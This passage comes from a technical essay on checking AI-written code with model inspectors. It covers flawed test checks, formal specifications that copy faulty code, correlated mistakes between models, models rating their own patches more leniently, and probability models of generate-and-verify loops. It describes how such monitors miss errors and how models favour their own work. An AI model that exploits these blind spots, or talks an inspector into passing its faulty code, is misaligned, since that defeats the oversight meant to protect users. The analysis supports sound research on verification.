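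The Inspector derives its checks from the task, without using the coder's page or the rubric later used to grade that page. An interaction check specifies an action, the part of the chart to act on, the expected effect and the expected result. For the heat map, one check might be to hover over a particular cell and confirm that a box appears with that cell's value.

A browser then carries out the action and records the page before and after. The Inspector compares the recording with the check, reads excerpts of the code to find a likely cause, and sends the coder a repair instruction linked to the failed check. The coder revises the page once.

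Keeping the code out of the planning step is sensible because a model that sees buggy code tends to treat the bug as intended. Haeri and Ghelichi hid the code from their test writer for the same reason.

Averaged over four models, the score for correct interactions rose from 58.4% with no revision to 62.9% with the Inspector. When the models criticised and revised their own code without a browser, the score fell to 55.0%. Running the page therefore seems to give the coder better feedback than rereading the code.

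Most of the gain in the interaction score probably came from fixing pages that didn't run, because those pages score zero for their interactions. With GPT-5.4 mini, the interaction score rose from 63.1% to 74.9%, but the share of pages that ran also rose, from 84.6% to 98.9%. Counting only the pages that ran, the score rose just from 74.6% to 75.7%, and for the other three models it fell slightly. The newly working pages may have been harder ones, which would hide some improvement. Still, this is weak evidence that the Inspector is good at correcting charts that run but respond wrongly.

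Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the Inspector, using only the smallest model, Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Version | Pages that ran | Interaction score |
|---|---|---|
| No Inspector | 58.4% | 31.3% |
| Full Inspector | 70.0% | 36.4% |
| Without execution diagnostics | 58.4% | 32.1% |
| Without code excerpts | 56.0% | 30.3% |
| With plain-text feedback not linked to checks | 49.6% | 26.5% |

Plain-text feedback produced worse pages than no inspection, so finding a fault isn't enough if the coder can't tell what to change. The table doesn't show how much the browser contributes, because the version without execution diagnostics still used recordings of the browser's actions. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the Inspector's checks were wrong.

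### When the check is wrong

A test can be wrong, even though a failed test looks more objective than a model's opinion. Liu, Dai and colleagues found 28 defects in the hidden checks for their software tasks while building and auditing them. Of these, 24 caused good work to fail and two let bad work pass. They had first blamed the model in 27 of the 28 cases.

These counts aren't error rates. They probably understate the wrong passes, because people investigate a surprising failure but can fail to notice a wrong pass.

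Liu, Dai and colleagues solved each case exactly as the specification instructed and measured the error. They found that four tolerances were too tight for the prescribed method to meet. Comparing a reference program with its own answers would not have revealed this kind of problem.

Other defects were found because several models gave the same "wrong" answer. Three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that disagreed with the reference, which had applied a scale factor that the specification never defined. Such agreement is a good reason to examine the check, but it doesn't prove the models right. In another case, four programs agreed on an area, but the reference value was still correct. The error was in the checking code, which measured areas in two different ways.

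The two checks that passed bad work failed for simpler reasons. One gave full marks for getting at least 90% of the cases right, so a tool that produced 12 correct circuits out of 13 passed, even though a proof had shown that the thirteenth was wrong. The other, the fluid-flow check, used the error measure that the program reported instead of recalculating it from the program's output. A research pipeline can avoid this mistake by computing a model's accuracy from its saved predictions and ignoring the figure in the coder's log.

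Models also write faulty checks for very short functions. *CodeSpecBench* (2026) describes cases in which GPT-5 solved a task correctly and then wrote a wrong check for it. One task was to make an internet address unclickable by putting each period in square brackets. GPT-5's solution passed all the tests, but its check required an output with no periods, so it would reject every correct answer. In another task, the check accepted −1 as well as the right answer, 15. A coder that revises working code until it passes a check like the first one will break it.

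### Proofs of the wrong specification

Unlike a set of tests, a formal proof covers every input the specification allows. To get one, a person or model writes the required behaviour as a formal specification in a logical language, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that the code satisfies it. A successful proof is useful only if the formal specification matches the original requirement.

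*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 500 correct and 903 incorrect C programs that people wrote for programming contests. Three models, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro, received each requirement and program without being told whether the program was correct. Each model then wrote a formal specification, and a verifier checked the program against it.

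A specification that matches the requirement should make the proof fail when the program is wrong. Only about a quarter of the incorrect programs got a specification that did this, with little difference between the models. This share is uncertain because the automated sorting of specifications agreed only moderately with people's judgements. The sorting also left 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications unclassified, and some of those may have been sound.

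Across the three models, the verifier approved an incorrect program in 185 of 2,709 attempts, or about 7%. In 111 of these, the specification matched the faulty code instead of the requirement. In the other 74, it was too weak to expose the fault. The first kind of error is particularly misleading because the verifier proves only that the code meets a specification containing the same fault.

An example from Wang and colleagues helps explain why a model would copy the code. The task is to count the cells in a diamond that grows one layer at a time, and the correct program uses the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the program, it copied the formula into the specification, and the proof went through immediately. When it was also given the requirement, it described how the diamond grows, and the verifier couldn't prove that this led to the same formula. If the program had used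 a wrong formula, copying it would have made the proof just as easy.

Correct programs were much more likely to be misjudged than incorrect ones. Given both the requirement and the code, the models produced a specification that the verifier could prove for only 18.5% of the correct programs. A pipeline that accepted only proven code would therefore reject more than 80% of correct programs.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues used HoarePrompt, in which a model describes in ordinary language what is true at each point in a program, then judges whether the program meets its requirement. On a subset of the programs, GPT-5.5 with this method rejected 12.5% of the correct ones and accepted 6.4% of the incorrect ones. With formal specifications, it failed to get a proof for 74.8% of correct programs and got one for 3.7% of incorrect ones. The formal method was stricter, but its acceptances were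 less reliable. If 20% of programs were faulty, about 3.5% of those with a proof would be faulty, compared with 1.8% of those that HoarePrompt accepted.

Having the models work out the expected behaviour from the requirement before they saw the code raised the number of faithful specifications for incorrect programs only from 676 to 680 out of 2,709. Adding rounds of revision, guided by the verifier and a model acting as judge, raised it to 799. But GPT-5.5's share peaked after the first revision and then fell. Wang and colleagues suggest that further revision may have moved its specifications towards the faulty code.

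## Shared mistakes, second inspectors and measuring what is missed

An inspector offers little protection if it makes the same mistake as the coder. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of agents that write engineering simulations, describes how Kimi K3 misread a material parameter in a task about hardening. The model used the wrong reading in both its program and its tests' expected results. The tests passed, but the program failed four of five benchmark checks.

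Kimi K3 wrote both the program and the tests. A separate inspector can still repeat the coder's mistake if it runs on the same model or one with similar training data, because wording that misleads one may mislead the other. It can also pick up a false statement from its instructions. In an experiment in *Verification Trap* (2026), models received a prompt that falsely stated that a function's input list was already sorted. They wrote fewer tests with unsorted lists, so their tests were less likely to expose code that only worked on sorted ones. If the plan itself contains the false statement, code that relies on it conforms to the plan, and even a perfect conformance check will pass it.

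The coder's justification can also mislead the inspector, as Moon and colleagues found with comments declaring the code correct. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes a test that a team could run on its own inspector. The team shows the inspector two copies of the same program, one with a long note defending it, then swaps their order and shows them again. If the inspector prefers the defended copy both times, the note must be the reason.

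Tests that a model writes may have the same weakness. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) argues that such tests reflect the error patterns of the models that write code. Its evidence is indirect. LeetCode's checker found errors in 20% of medium and 40% of hard solutions that had passed another benchmark's tests, but that benchmark may just have had too few tests.

### How often models make the same mistakes

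In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong options. In a second set, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

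An inspector that checks an answer by solving the problem itself will accept a wrong answer whenever it reaches the same one. Kim and colleagues measured this effect by grading every model against one model's answers instead of the answer key. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, especially those from the same company as the grader.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for each model's real accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the small Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which had scored 10 points higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions. Across 130 models, the more accurate ones also made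 more similar mistakes.

Those questions tested general knowledge and reasoning, and the models are now old. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) provides newer evidence from programming. Eighteen models attempted 63 hard contest problems, and all 18 failed the same five (7.9%). A statistical model based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted only about a third of that rate, so comparing models in pairs can understate how often a whole group fails together. Five problems are a small sample. The models were also writing solutions, not inspecting them, and an inspector might spot a fault in a solution to a problem it couldn't solve itself.

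### Whether a model favours its own code

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reported early evidence that models rate their own text above text that people consider equally good. For code, the effect looks small. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, the share of Java functions that GPT-4-turbo accepted exceeded the share that passed the tests by 41 percentage points for its own code and by 19 to 35 points for the other seven models' code. Its bias toward its own code was statistically significant, but the effect size was negligible. None of the other seven judges significantly favoured its own code.

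A model that prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one may be favouring its own work, or it may be unable to tell which answer is right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that models favoured their own wrong answers mainly on problems they were bad at solving.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge is just as likely to prefer that one, it isn't favouring itself. When they repeated four earlier studies with this control, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The 2025 paper found that long reasoning before the verdict reduced the bias, but Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence of this with their control.

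The remedy depends on the explanation. If a model favours its own work, almost any other model would make a better inspector. If it can't tell whether code is correct on hard problems, the pipeline needs a more capable inspector or a way to run the code.

The position of the code in the conversation has a clearer effect. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) had models write patches for real software issues and rate them from 0 to 10 for correctness. The study's ten models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. When a patch appeared in a new conversation as something the user had supplied, models rated a working patch above a faulty one in about 99% of pairs. This fell to 92% when the patch appeared in the model's own previous turn, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single response. Ratings rose most for faulty patches, so the likely result is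 more false acceptances. Simply telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect.

### A fresh session or a different model

Starting the inspector in a new session is an easy precaution, but the evidence that it catches more errors is mixed. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, then had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. A fresh session that saw only the finished piece had an F1 score of 28.6%. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, but a single review there scored 27.1%, and its difference from the fresh session could be due to chance. A fresh session that also saw the original request scored 23.8%. This drop could also be due to chance, but it is a little discouraging because an inspector always needs the plan. Every setup missed more than 70% of the errors.

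*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) reports a clearer benefit. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small software services and its own tests for them. Other agents then wrote tests in fresh sessions, and the researchers measured how many of 46 planted faults each set of tests caught.

| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|
| The coder, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 in a fresh session, from the specification alone | 90.6% |
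| The same, with more tests after reading the code | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5 in a fresh session, from the specification and then the code | 85.1% |

The coder had often implemented a subtle rule correctly but never tested it, so its tests still passed when a planted fault broke that rule. Part of the fresh session's advantage may also come from extra work, because after reading the code it saw altered versions that its tests had missed and could add tests for them. GPT-5.5 had the same opportunity and did no better than the coder, but it was the only model from another company, so the result could reflect its ability at this task.

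All the coder's finished programs were correct, so this experiment couldn't show whether a fresh copy of a model would catch the coder's misreadings. One result hints that it might. Sion and April had deliberately left five points in one specification vague. The fresh Claude session asked about two of them in most runs, while the coder and GPT-5.5 never asked about any.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested every pairing of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 programming problems. The reviewer read the problem and the draft, then had to return a final program without being able to run anything.

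| Coder | Reviewer | Wrong drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | – | – | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | – | – | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 82.8% |

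GPT-5.5 fixed the same number of Claude's errors as Claude did, but broke four times as many correct programs. If a different model were useful mainly because it makes different mistakes, GPT-5.5 should have fixed more. Claude was the stronger solver, and the reviewer's skill explains the results better than its difference from the coder. The instructions may also have encouraged harmful rewriting, because the reviewer had to return a program every time and couldn't simply approve the draft.

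A developer should therefore start the inspector in a fresh session and choose the most accurate model available. Using a different model family might also help, but these experiments don't show that it does.

### What a second inspector adds

Suppose two inspectors each miss 40% of deviations. If their misses are independent, both miss the same deviation 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. If they always miss the same deviations, the figure is 40%, and the second inspector finds nothing new. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that covers the cases in between:

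joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are independent. If both miss rates are 40%, the formula becomes 0.16 + 0.24ρ.

Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.25 when pairs of models judged whether factual statements were true. If the same figure applied to the two code inspectors in the example, their joint miss rate would be 22%. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, which would cut the joint miss rate in the example only from 24.6% to 22.2%. Reducing each inspector's own miss rate from 40% to 30% would help much more, cutting the joint miss rate from 24.6% to 16.6% even with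 the correlation still at 0.36.

Adding more inspectors brings diminishing returns. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how two sentences relate, for instance whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. By a standard formula, 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited panel would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagree on, so the result may be worse than it would be for a clear plan.

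A second inspector also makes false rejections of its own. The next table shows a hypothetical case in which 200 of 1,000 pieces of code deviate from the plan, and each inspector misses 40% of deviations and rejects 10% of conforming code.

| Rule | Deviating pieces rejected | Conforming pieces rejected | Rejections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One inspector | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| Reject if either rejects, with independent errors | 168 | 152 | 53% |
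| Reject if either rejects, with identical misses but independent false rejections | 120 | 152 | 44% |
| Reject only if both reject, with independent errors | 72 | 8 | 90% |

The third row is the worst outcome because the second inspector catches nothing new but nearly doubles the false rejections. Requiring both inspectors to reject makes rejections far more trustworthy, but lets through 128 of the 200 deviating pieces.

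False rejections add up across tests in the same way. Only 0.7% of the tests from Sion and April's best setup were wrong, but when any failed test was enough to block a release, that setup blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs. The count was 14 of 15 before the researchers corrected for a fault in their test-running software.

### Planting deviations to measure the miss rate

A team can measure how often its inspector misses violations without labelling months of past verdicts. Someone changes conforming code so that it violates one known requirement, and records the change. The inspector then reviews the altered code among unaltered pieces, without being told which is which, and the team counts the misses.

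If the inspector catches all 59 planted deviations, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 5%, because an inspector that missed 5% of deviations would catch all 59 only 0.95⁵⁹ = 4.8% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same bound. One miss in 59 raises the bound to about 8%, and a 1% bound requires 299 cases without a miss. The bound is looser for any one type of deviation because there are fewer cases of each. If 20 of the 59 were omitted steps, catching all 20 shows only that the miss rate for omissions is probably below 14%.

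The bound applies only to deviations like the planted ones, and real ones may be harder to find, as they were in SCICOQA. Planted deviations are safer to rely on if they are based on the coder's own past mistakes and include omissions and additions as well as changed lines. The test should also reproduce the inspector's normal working conditions. If the inspector usually reviews code in the session that produced it, testing it on code from elsewhere will probably make it look more reliable than it is, as Khullar and colleagues warn.

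Planted deviations cannot be used to measure false rejection, so the team also needs code that it knows conforms to the plan. *Veritas* (2026) tested model-written checking programs on 33 command-line tasks, using correct solutions, empty ones, and truncated or corrupted copies of correct ones. The paper's own system, also called Veritas, rejected 97% of the empty solutions and 89% of the damaged ones. But it accepted only 45% of the correct solutions, a weakness that a test with only bad code would have missed.

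The conforming examples should also vary. *VerifierBench* (2026) examined 16 model-written checking programs that imposed conditions the task didn't justify. Eight passed their own tests because every correct solution in those tests happened to meet the extra condition. A test set can avoid this by including code that satisfies the plan in an unusual way.

### Correcting the share of code that the inspector flags

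With both error rates in hand, a team can estimate how much of its code really deviates. The Rogan-Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to correct for imperfect medical tests, is the earlier correction for acceptance rates written in terms of rejections:

true deviation rate = (share flagged − false rejection rate) / (recall − false rejection rate)

Suppose an inspector flags 10% of a pipeline's code. It has a recall of 46.7%, the best result on SCICOQA's real mismatches, and an assumed false rejection rate of 5%. SCICOQA counts mismatches, not whole pieces of code, so the example also assumes that no piece has more than one deviation. The estimated share of code that deviates from the plan is then (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.467 − 0.05), or about 12%.

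In 1,000 pieces, 120 would deviate. The inspector would flag 56 of them, along with 44 conforming pieces, and pass the other 64. The flagged share of 10% is close to the true 12% only because the 44 false rejections offset most of the 64 misses.

When few pieces are flagged, the estimated share of deviating code depends heavily on the false rejection rate. If the team had tested 59 conforming pieces and the inspector had rejected three, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%. At 1%, the estimate would be about 20%. At 10% or more, false rejections alone could account for every flag, and the estimate would be zero. A team with little deviating code therefore needs to test its inspector on a few hundred conforming pieces before it can rely on the corrected estimate.

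### Estimating what both inspectors missed

Capture-recapture estimates the number of undiscovered deviations without planting any. Ecologists use it to count animals by marking the ones they catch, releasing them, and seeing how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. With code, two inspectors search the same repository separately, and the team compares the inspectors' lists.

Suppose the first inspector finds 12 real deviations, the second finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second inspector found half of the first one's 12. If it also found half of all the deviations, its 10 finds mean there are 20 in total. The general formula multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap, which here gives 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the inspectors found 16 different deviations, so about 4 remain undiscovered.

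This works only if one inspector finding a deviation doesn't change the chance that the other finds it. Gorbett and colleagues note that methods for estimating error rates from agreement typically assume independent errors, and fail when models share mistakes. Suppose the repository also contains 10 deviations that neither inspector can detect because both misread the same sentence in the plan. The two lists would not change, so the estimate would still be 20 when the true total is 30.

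Partly shared blind spots also distort the estimate. Suppose a project has 100 deviations and two inspectors each find 60. If their misses are independent, they find 36 in common, and the formula correctly gives 100. If their misses have a correlation of 0.25, they find 42 in common and 78 altogether. The formula then gives about 86, which leaves an estimated eight deviations unfound when there are 22. If both inspectors find exactly the same 60, the estimate is that none remain, although 40 do.

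False reports can instead make the estimate too high. If two of the deviations on each list in the first example were false and the six shared ones were real, the correct calculation would be 10 × 8 / 6, or about 13 instead of 20. Someone therefore has to check the findings before counting them. The estimate will also be too high if the inspectors specialise in different kinds of deviation, as when one searches from the plan to the code and the other from the code to the plan.

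Because the lists are so short, chance also affects the estimate. One fewer shared finding would raise it from 20 to 24. Combining results from several repositories would make the estimate steadier but wouldn't correct for problems that both searchers tend to miss. A person working from the original plan would be a better second searcher, because they are less likely than another language model to miss the same things.

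## The mathematics of a loop with an unreliable inspector

An inspector's error rates describe a single verdict, but in most pipelines a rejection leads to more code and another inspection. How the inspector's errors affect the finished code depends on whether the coder starts from scratch, revises the rejected version, or keeps adding to a project over many rounds. Each case needs its own model, and all three models treat code as either conforming to the plan or deviating from it.

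### Fresh drafts until one passes

In the simplest loop, the coder writes a draft and the inspector accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the coder starts again without looking at the old draft. Three numbers describe this loop:

- p is the chance that a draft conforms to the plan.
- a is the chance that the inspector accepts a deviating draft (false acceptance).
- r is the chance that it rejects a conforming draft (false rejection).

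The model assumes that these numbers are the same in every round, that drafts are independent, and that the loop runs until the inspector accepts a draft.

In any round, the inspector accepts a conforming draft with probability p(1 − r) and a deviating one with probability (1 − p)a. The chance that the loop ends in that round is the sum of the two:

s = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

The loop therefore takes 1/s rounds on average, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six. The share of accepted code that conforms is the first term divided by the sum:

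conformance = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a]

Suppose 60% of drafts conform, and the inspector accepts 10% of deviating drafts and rejects 30% of conforming ones. Then s = 0.42 + 0.04 = 0.46. The loop takes about 2.2 rounds, and 91.3% of accepted code conforms. A more lenient inspector might miss 53.3% of deviations, as the best models did on SCICOQA's real cases, and reject only 5% of conforming drafts. With that inspector, the loop takes about 1.3 rounds, but only 72.8% of accepted code conforms.

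*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the same two formulas for any generator and verifier. The second is easier to use as odds. The odds that an uninspected draft conforms are p/(1 − p), and multiplying them by (1 − r)/a gives the odds for accepted code. This multiplier is 7 for the first inspector and only about 1.8 for the lenient one.

### Why more retries do not raise the ceiling

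The number of rounds doesn't appear in the conformance formula. A draft that the inspector accepts in round nine is as likely to conform as one it accepts in round one, because both came from the same coder and passed the same check.

Extra rounds only reduce the chance that the loop ends with no accepted code. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the exact chance of accepting conforming code within N rounds, which in the notation used here is [p(1 − r)/s] × [1 − (1 − s)^N]. The next table applies this formula to the first inspector.

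| Maximum rounds | Accepted and conforming | Accepted and deviating | Nothing accepted | Conforming share of accepted code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.0% | 4.0% | 54.0% | 91.3% |
| 3 | 76.9% | 7.3% | 15.7% | 91.3% |
| 10 | 91.1% | 8.7% | 0.2% | 91.3% |

With a single round, the inspector lowers the share of tasks that end with conforming code from 60% to 42%, because the coder cannot try again after a false rejection. Iyengar found this effect in recorded attempts at real software issues, where filtering one attempt per issue through a model-based verifier cut the share resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

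In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write many solutions to short Python problems, used the benchmarks' original tests as the inspector, and checked the accepted solutions with more thorough tests. Because of the ceiling, several weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited retries. Likewise, the loop with the lenient inspector above can never do better than 72.8%, so a coder whose drafts conform 75% of the time would beat it with one uninspected draft.

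The ceiling can be low in practice. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), a study of models that write logic programs and correct them in a loop, reports that 5% to 37% of the programs that passed the loop's check were wrong, depending on the model.

### When tasks differ in difficulty

Real tasks don't all have the same p, and this makes retries less useful than the first model predicts. Iyengar gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which solves an average problem on a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The real figure is 61%, because Llama almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

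When the inspector is unreliable, differences in task difficulty also make later acceptances less trustworthy. Stroebl and colleagues model this with two kinds of task, using values they observed for Llama 3.1 8B. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total, and 87% of drafts for them are correct, compared with 13% for hard tasks. The tests accept a quarter of wrong drafts and never reject a correct one. Working through their example round by round gives the following shares of all tasks.

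| Round | Correct drafts accepted | Wrong drafts accepted | Correct share of that round's acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 83.5% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% | 58.0% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 41.8% |
| All later rounds | 4.4% | 7.3% | 37.7% |

Most easy tasks finish in round one, so later rounds contain mainly hard tasks, which the coder usually gets wrong. The share of accepted code that is correct falls from 83.5% with one round to 71.6% with unlimited rounds.

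Stopping early can therefore be better even if computation is free. If accepting a wrong draft does twice as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the second round in this example already does more harm than good. Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments. When a wrong solution did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison. A pipeline that still has no accepted draft after several rounds should probably pass the task to a person or a stronger coder.

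### How strict the inspector should be

False rejections add rounds to the loop and also lower conformance. Stroebl and colleagues are therefore only partly right to consider them less of a problem than false acceptances on the grounds that the coder can try again. In the first example, reducing false rejection from 30% to zero would cut the average number of rounds from 2.2 to 1.6 and raise conformance from 91.3% to 93.8%. If false rejection instead rose to 90%, the inspector would accept conforming and deviating drafts equally often, and conformance would fall to 60%, the same as with no inspector.

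Making an inspector stricter therefore raises conformance only if a falls by a larger factor than 1 − r. Suppose a stricter setting reduces false acceptance from 10% to 2% but raises false rejection from 30% to 86%. Both a and 1 − r fall by a factor of five, so conformance stays at 91.3% while the average number of rounds rises from 2.2 to about 11.

Dorner and colleagues describe this tradeoff with the ROC curve. If an inspector gives each draft a score, a developer can choose how high the score must be for the inspector to accept the draft. The ROC curve plots 1 − r against a for every possible threshold. As the threshold rises, both numbers usually approach zero, and the curve's slope near zero determines the best conformance that the loop can reach:

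limit = (slope × p) / (slope × p + 1 − p)

With p = 0.6, the limit is 91.3% for a slope of 7 and 98.7% for a slope of 50. It is 100% only if some threshold accepts some conforming drafts and no deviating ones, or if the slope grows without bound.

Results at a lenient setting reveal almost nothing about this slope, because they depend on a different part of the curve. Dorner and colleagues prove that two inspectors can perform identically when using little compute, then diverge completely as the threshold rises, with one approaching perfect accuracy and the other approaching zero. Even if stricter thresholds never make results worse, the second inspector's results can stop improving. They also found this divergence in experiments on mathematics problems. A team that sees early gains from a stricter setting can't assume they will continue.

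Measuring a strict inspector's false-acceptance rate takes many examples. With p = 0.6 and GPT-4o's error rates from Jin and Chen's tests on HumanEval, the verdict-only prompt would give 97.8% conformance in 2.2 rounds. The longest prompt, which produced no false acceptances, appears to give 100% in 6.2 rounds. But zero false acceptances among 164 buggy programs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.8%, and at that rate conformance would be only 95.6%. The longest prompt could therefore give higher or lower conformance than the verdict-only prompt, and it would take nearly three times as many rounds.

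The error rates can also change with the coder. Iyengar found that HumanEval's tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an old and weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, although they seem to have found that weaker models produce more false positives. The two papers define false positives differently. Stroebl and colleagues measure how much of the accepted code is wrong, while Iyengar measures how much of the wrong code the tests accept.

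Both results can be true. Suppose 10% of a weak coder's drafts are correct and the tests accept 1.5% of the rest. Then 88% of its accepted drafts are correct. If 90% of a strong coder's drafts are correct and the tests accept 31% of the rest, 97% of its accepted drafts are correct. The strong coder's mistakes are harder to catch, but it makes far fewer of them. A team that upgrades its coder therefore has to measure a and r again.

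### Several checks and several steps

Requiring several checks to accept the same draft raises the probability that accepted code conforms to the plan, which retrying does not. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives the result for independent checks. With t checks, the odds of conformance become p/(1 − p) × [(1 − r)/a]^t. In the first example, a second check raises conformance from 91.3% to 98.7%. It also rejects more drafts, because conforming code has to pass twice, so the average number of drafts needed for an acceptance rises from 2.2 to 3.4.

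The gain matters more when a project has several steps that must all be right. If each step goes through its own loop with a conformance of 91.3%, the chance that ten steps all conform is 0.913¹⁰, or about 40%. With two independent checks per step, that chance rises to about 87%.

The assumption that checks err independently is the weak point, as the earlier evidence on shared mistakes suggests. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) extends the theory to checks that tend to miss the same errors. In its example, half the drafts are correct, each check misses 30% of the wrong ones on average, and no check rejects a correct draft.

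| Number of checks | Accepted drafts that are correct, independent misses | The same, with a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

Each check removes the errors that are easy to spot, so those left for the next check are harder to find. If the inspector can never detect some errors, no number of checks will remove them, and the share of correct code levels off below 100%.

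Adding checks can make the result worse if some correct drafts are also unusually likely to fail. In another of Han's examples, 69.0% of accepted drafts are correct after one check and 78.7% after five, but only 62.3% after twenty. By then the checks have rejected most of the correct drafts, and the wrong drafts that remain are the ones that nearly always pass. These figures are calculated from chosen values, and Han tested the methods only on simulated data. Still, they are a good reason to measure how often repeated checks miss the same thing before multiplying error rates together.

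### Revising the rejected code

Most coding loops send the inspector's comments to the coder, which edits the existing code instead of starting again. The second model adds f, the chance that the coder completely repairs deviating code after a rejection, and b, the chance that it breaks conforming code after a rejection. Under the model's assumptions, both chances stay the same in every round and the coder changes nothing after an acceptance.

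Let x be the chance that the loop ends with conforming code if the current version conforms, and let y be the same chance if it deviates. A conforming version can pass at once, or the inspector can reject it, after which the coder either leaves it conforming or breaks it. A deviating version has to get rejected before it can improve. This gives two equations:

x = (1 − r) + r[(1 − b)x + by]

y = (1 − a)[fx + (1 − f)y]

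The second equation can be rearranged as y = gx, where

g = (1 − a)f / [1 − (1 − a)(1 − f)]

Putting this into the first gives

x = (1 − r) / [1 − r(1 − b) − rbg]

The first draft conforms with chance p, so the share of accepted code that conforms is px + (1 − p)y.

Suppose p = 0.6, both error rates are 0.3, f = 0.6 and b = 0.1. Then g is 0.583, x is 0.982 and y is 0.573, so 81.9% of accepted code conforms. A stricter inspector, with a = 0.05 and r = 0.7, raises this to 95.0%. It wrongly rejects most conforming code at each check, but the coder rarely breaks that code while revising it, so it usually still conforms when the inspector eventually accepts it.

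Starting from scratch is a special case of this model, with f = p and b = 1 − p. With error rates of 0.3, fresh drafts would reach only 77.8%. Since f equals p in this example, revision does better only because the coder keeps most of the conforming code that the inspector wrongly rejects.

The first draft's quality matters in this loop because the inspector can pass a draft that deviates from the plan before the coder has had any chance to repair it. If the coder kept revising forever, the quality of the first draft would have no effect on the final code.

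### What a limit of three rounds does

Pipelines usually have to stop at some point. For example, the loop for editing diagram code in *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (Reux, Acher and colleagues, 2026) stopped after five rounds. The next table shows three rounds for both inspectors, counting the first draft and its inspection as round one.

| | Balanced inspector (a = r = 0.3) | Strict inspector (a = 0.05, r = 0.7) |
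|---|---|---|
| Average rounds with no limit | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Conforming share of accepted code, no limit | 81.9% | 95.0% |
| Conforming share of accepted code, three rounds | 81.3% | 93.5% |
| Tasks ending with accepted, conforming code | 75.2% | 51.0% |
| Tasks ending with accepted, deviating code | 17.3% | 3.6% |
| Tasks ending with nothing accepted | 7.6% | 45.5% |

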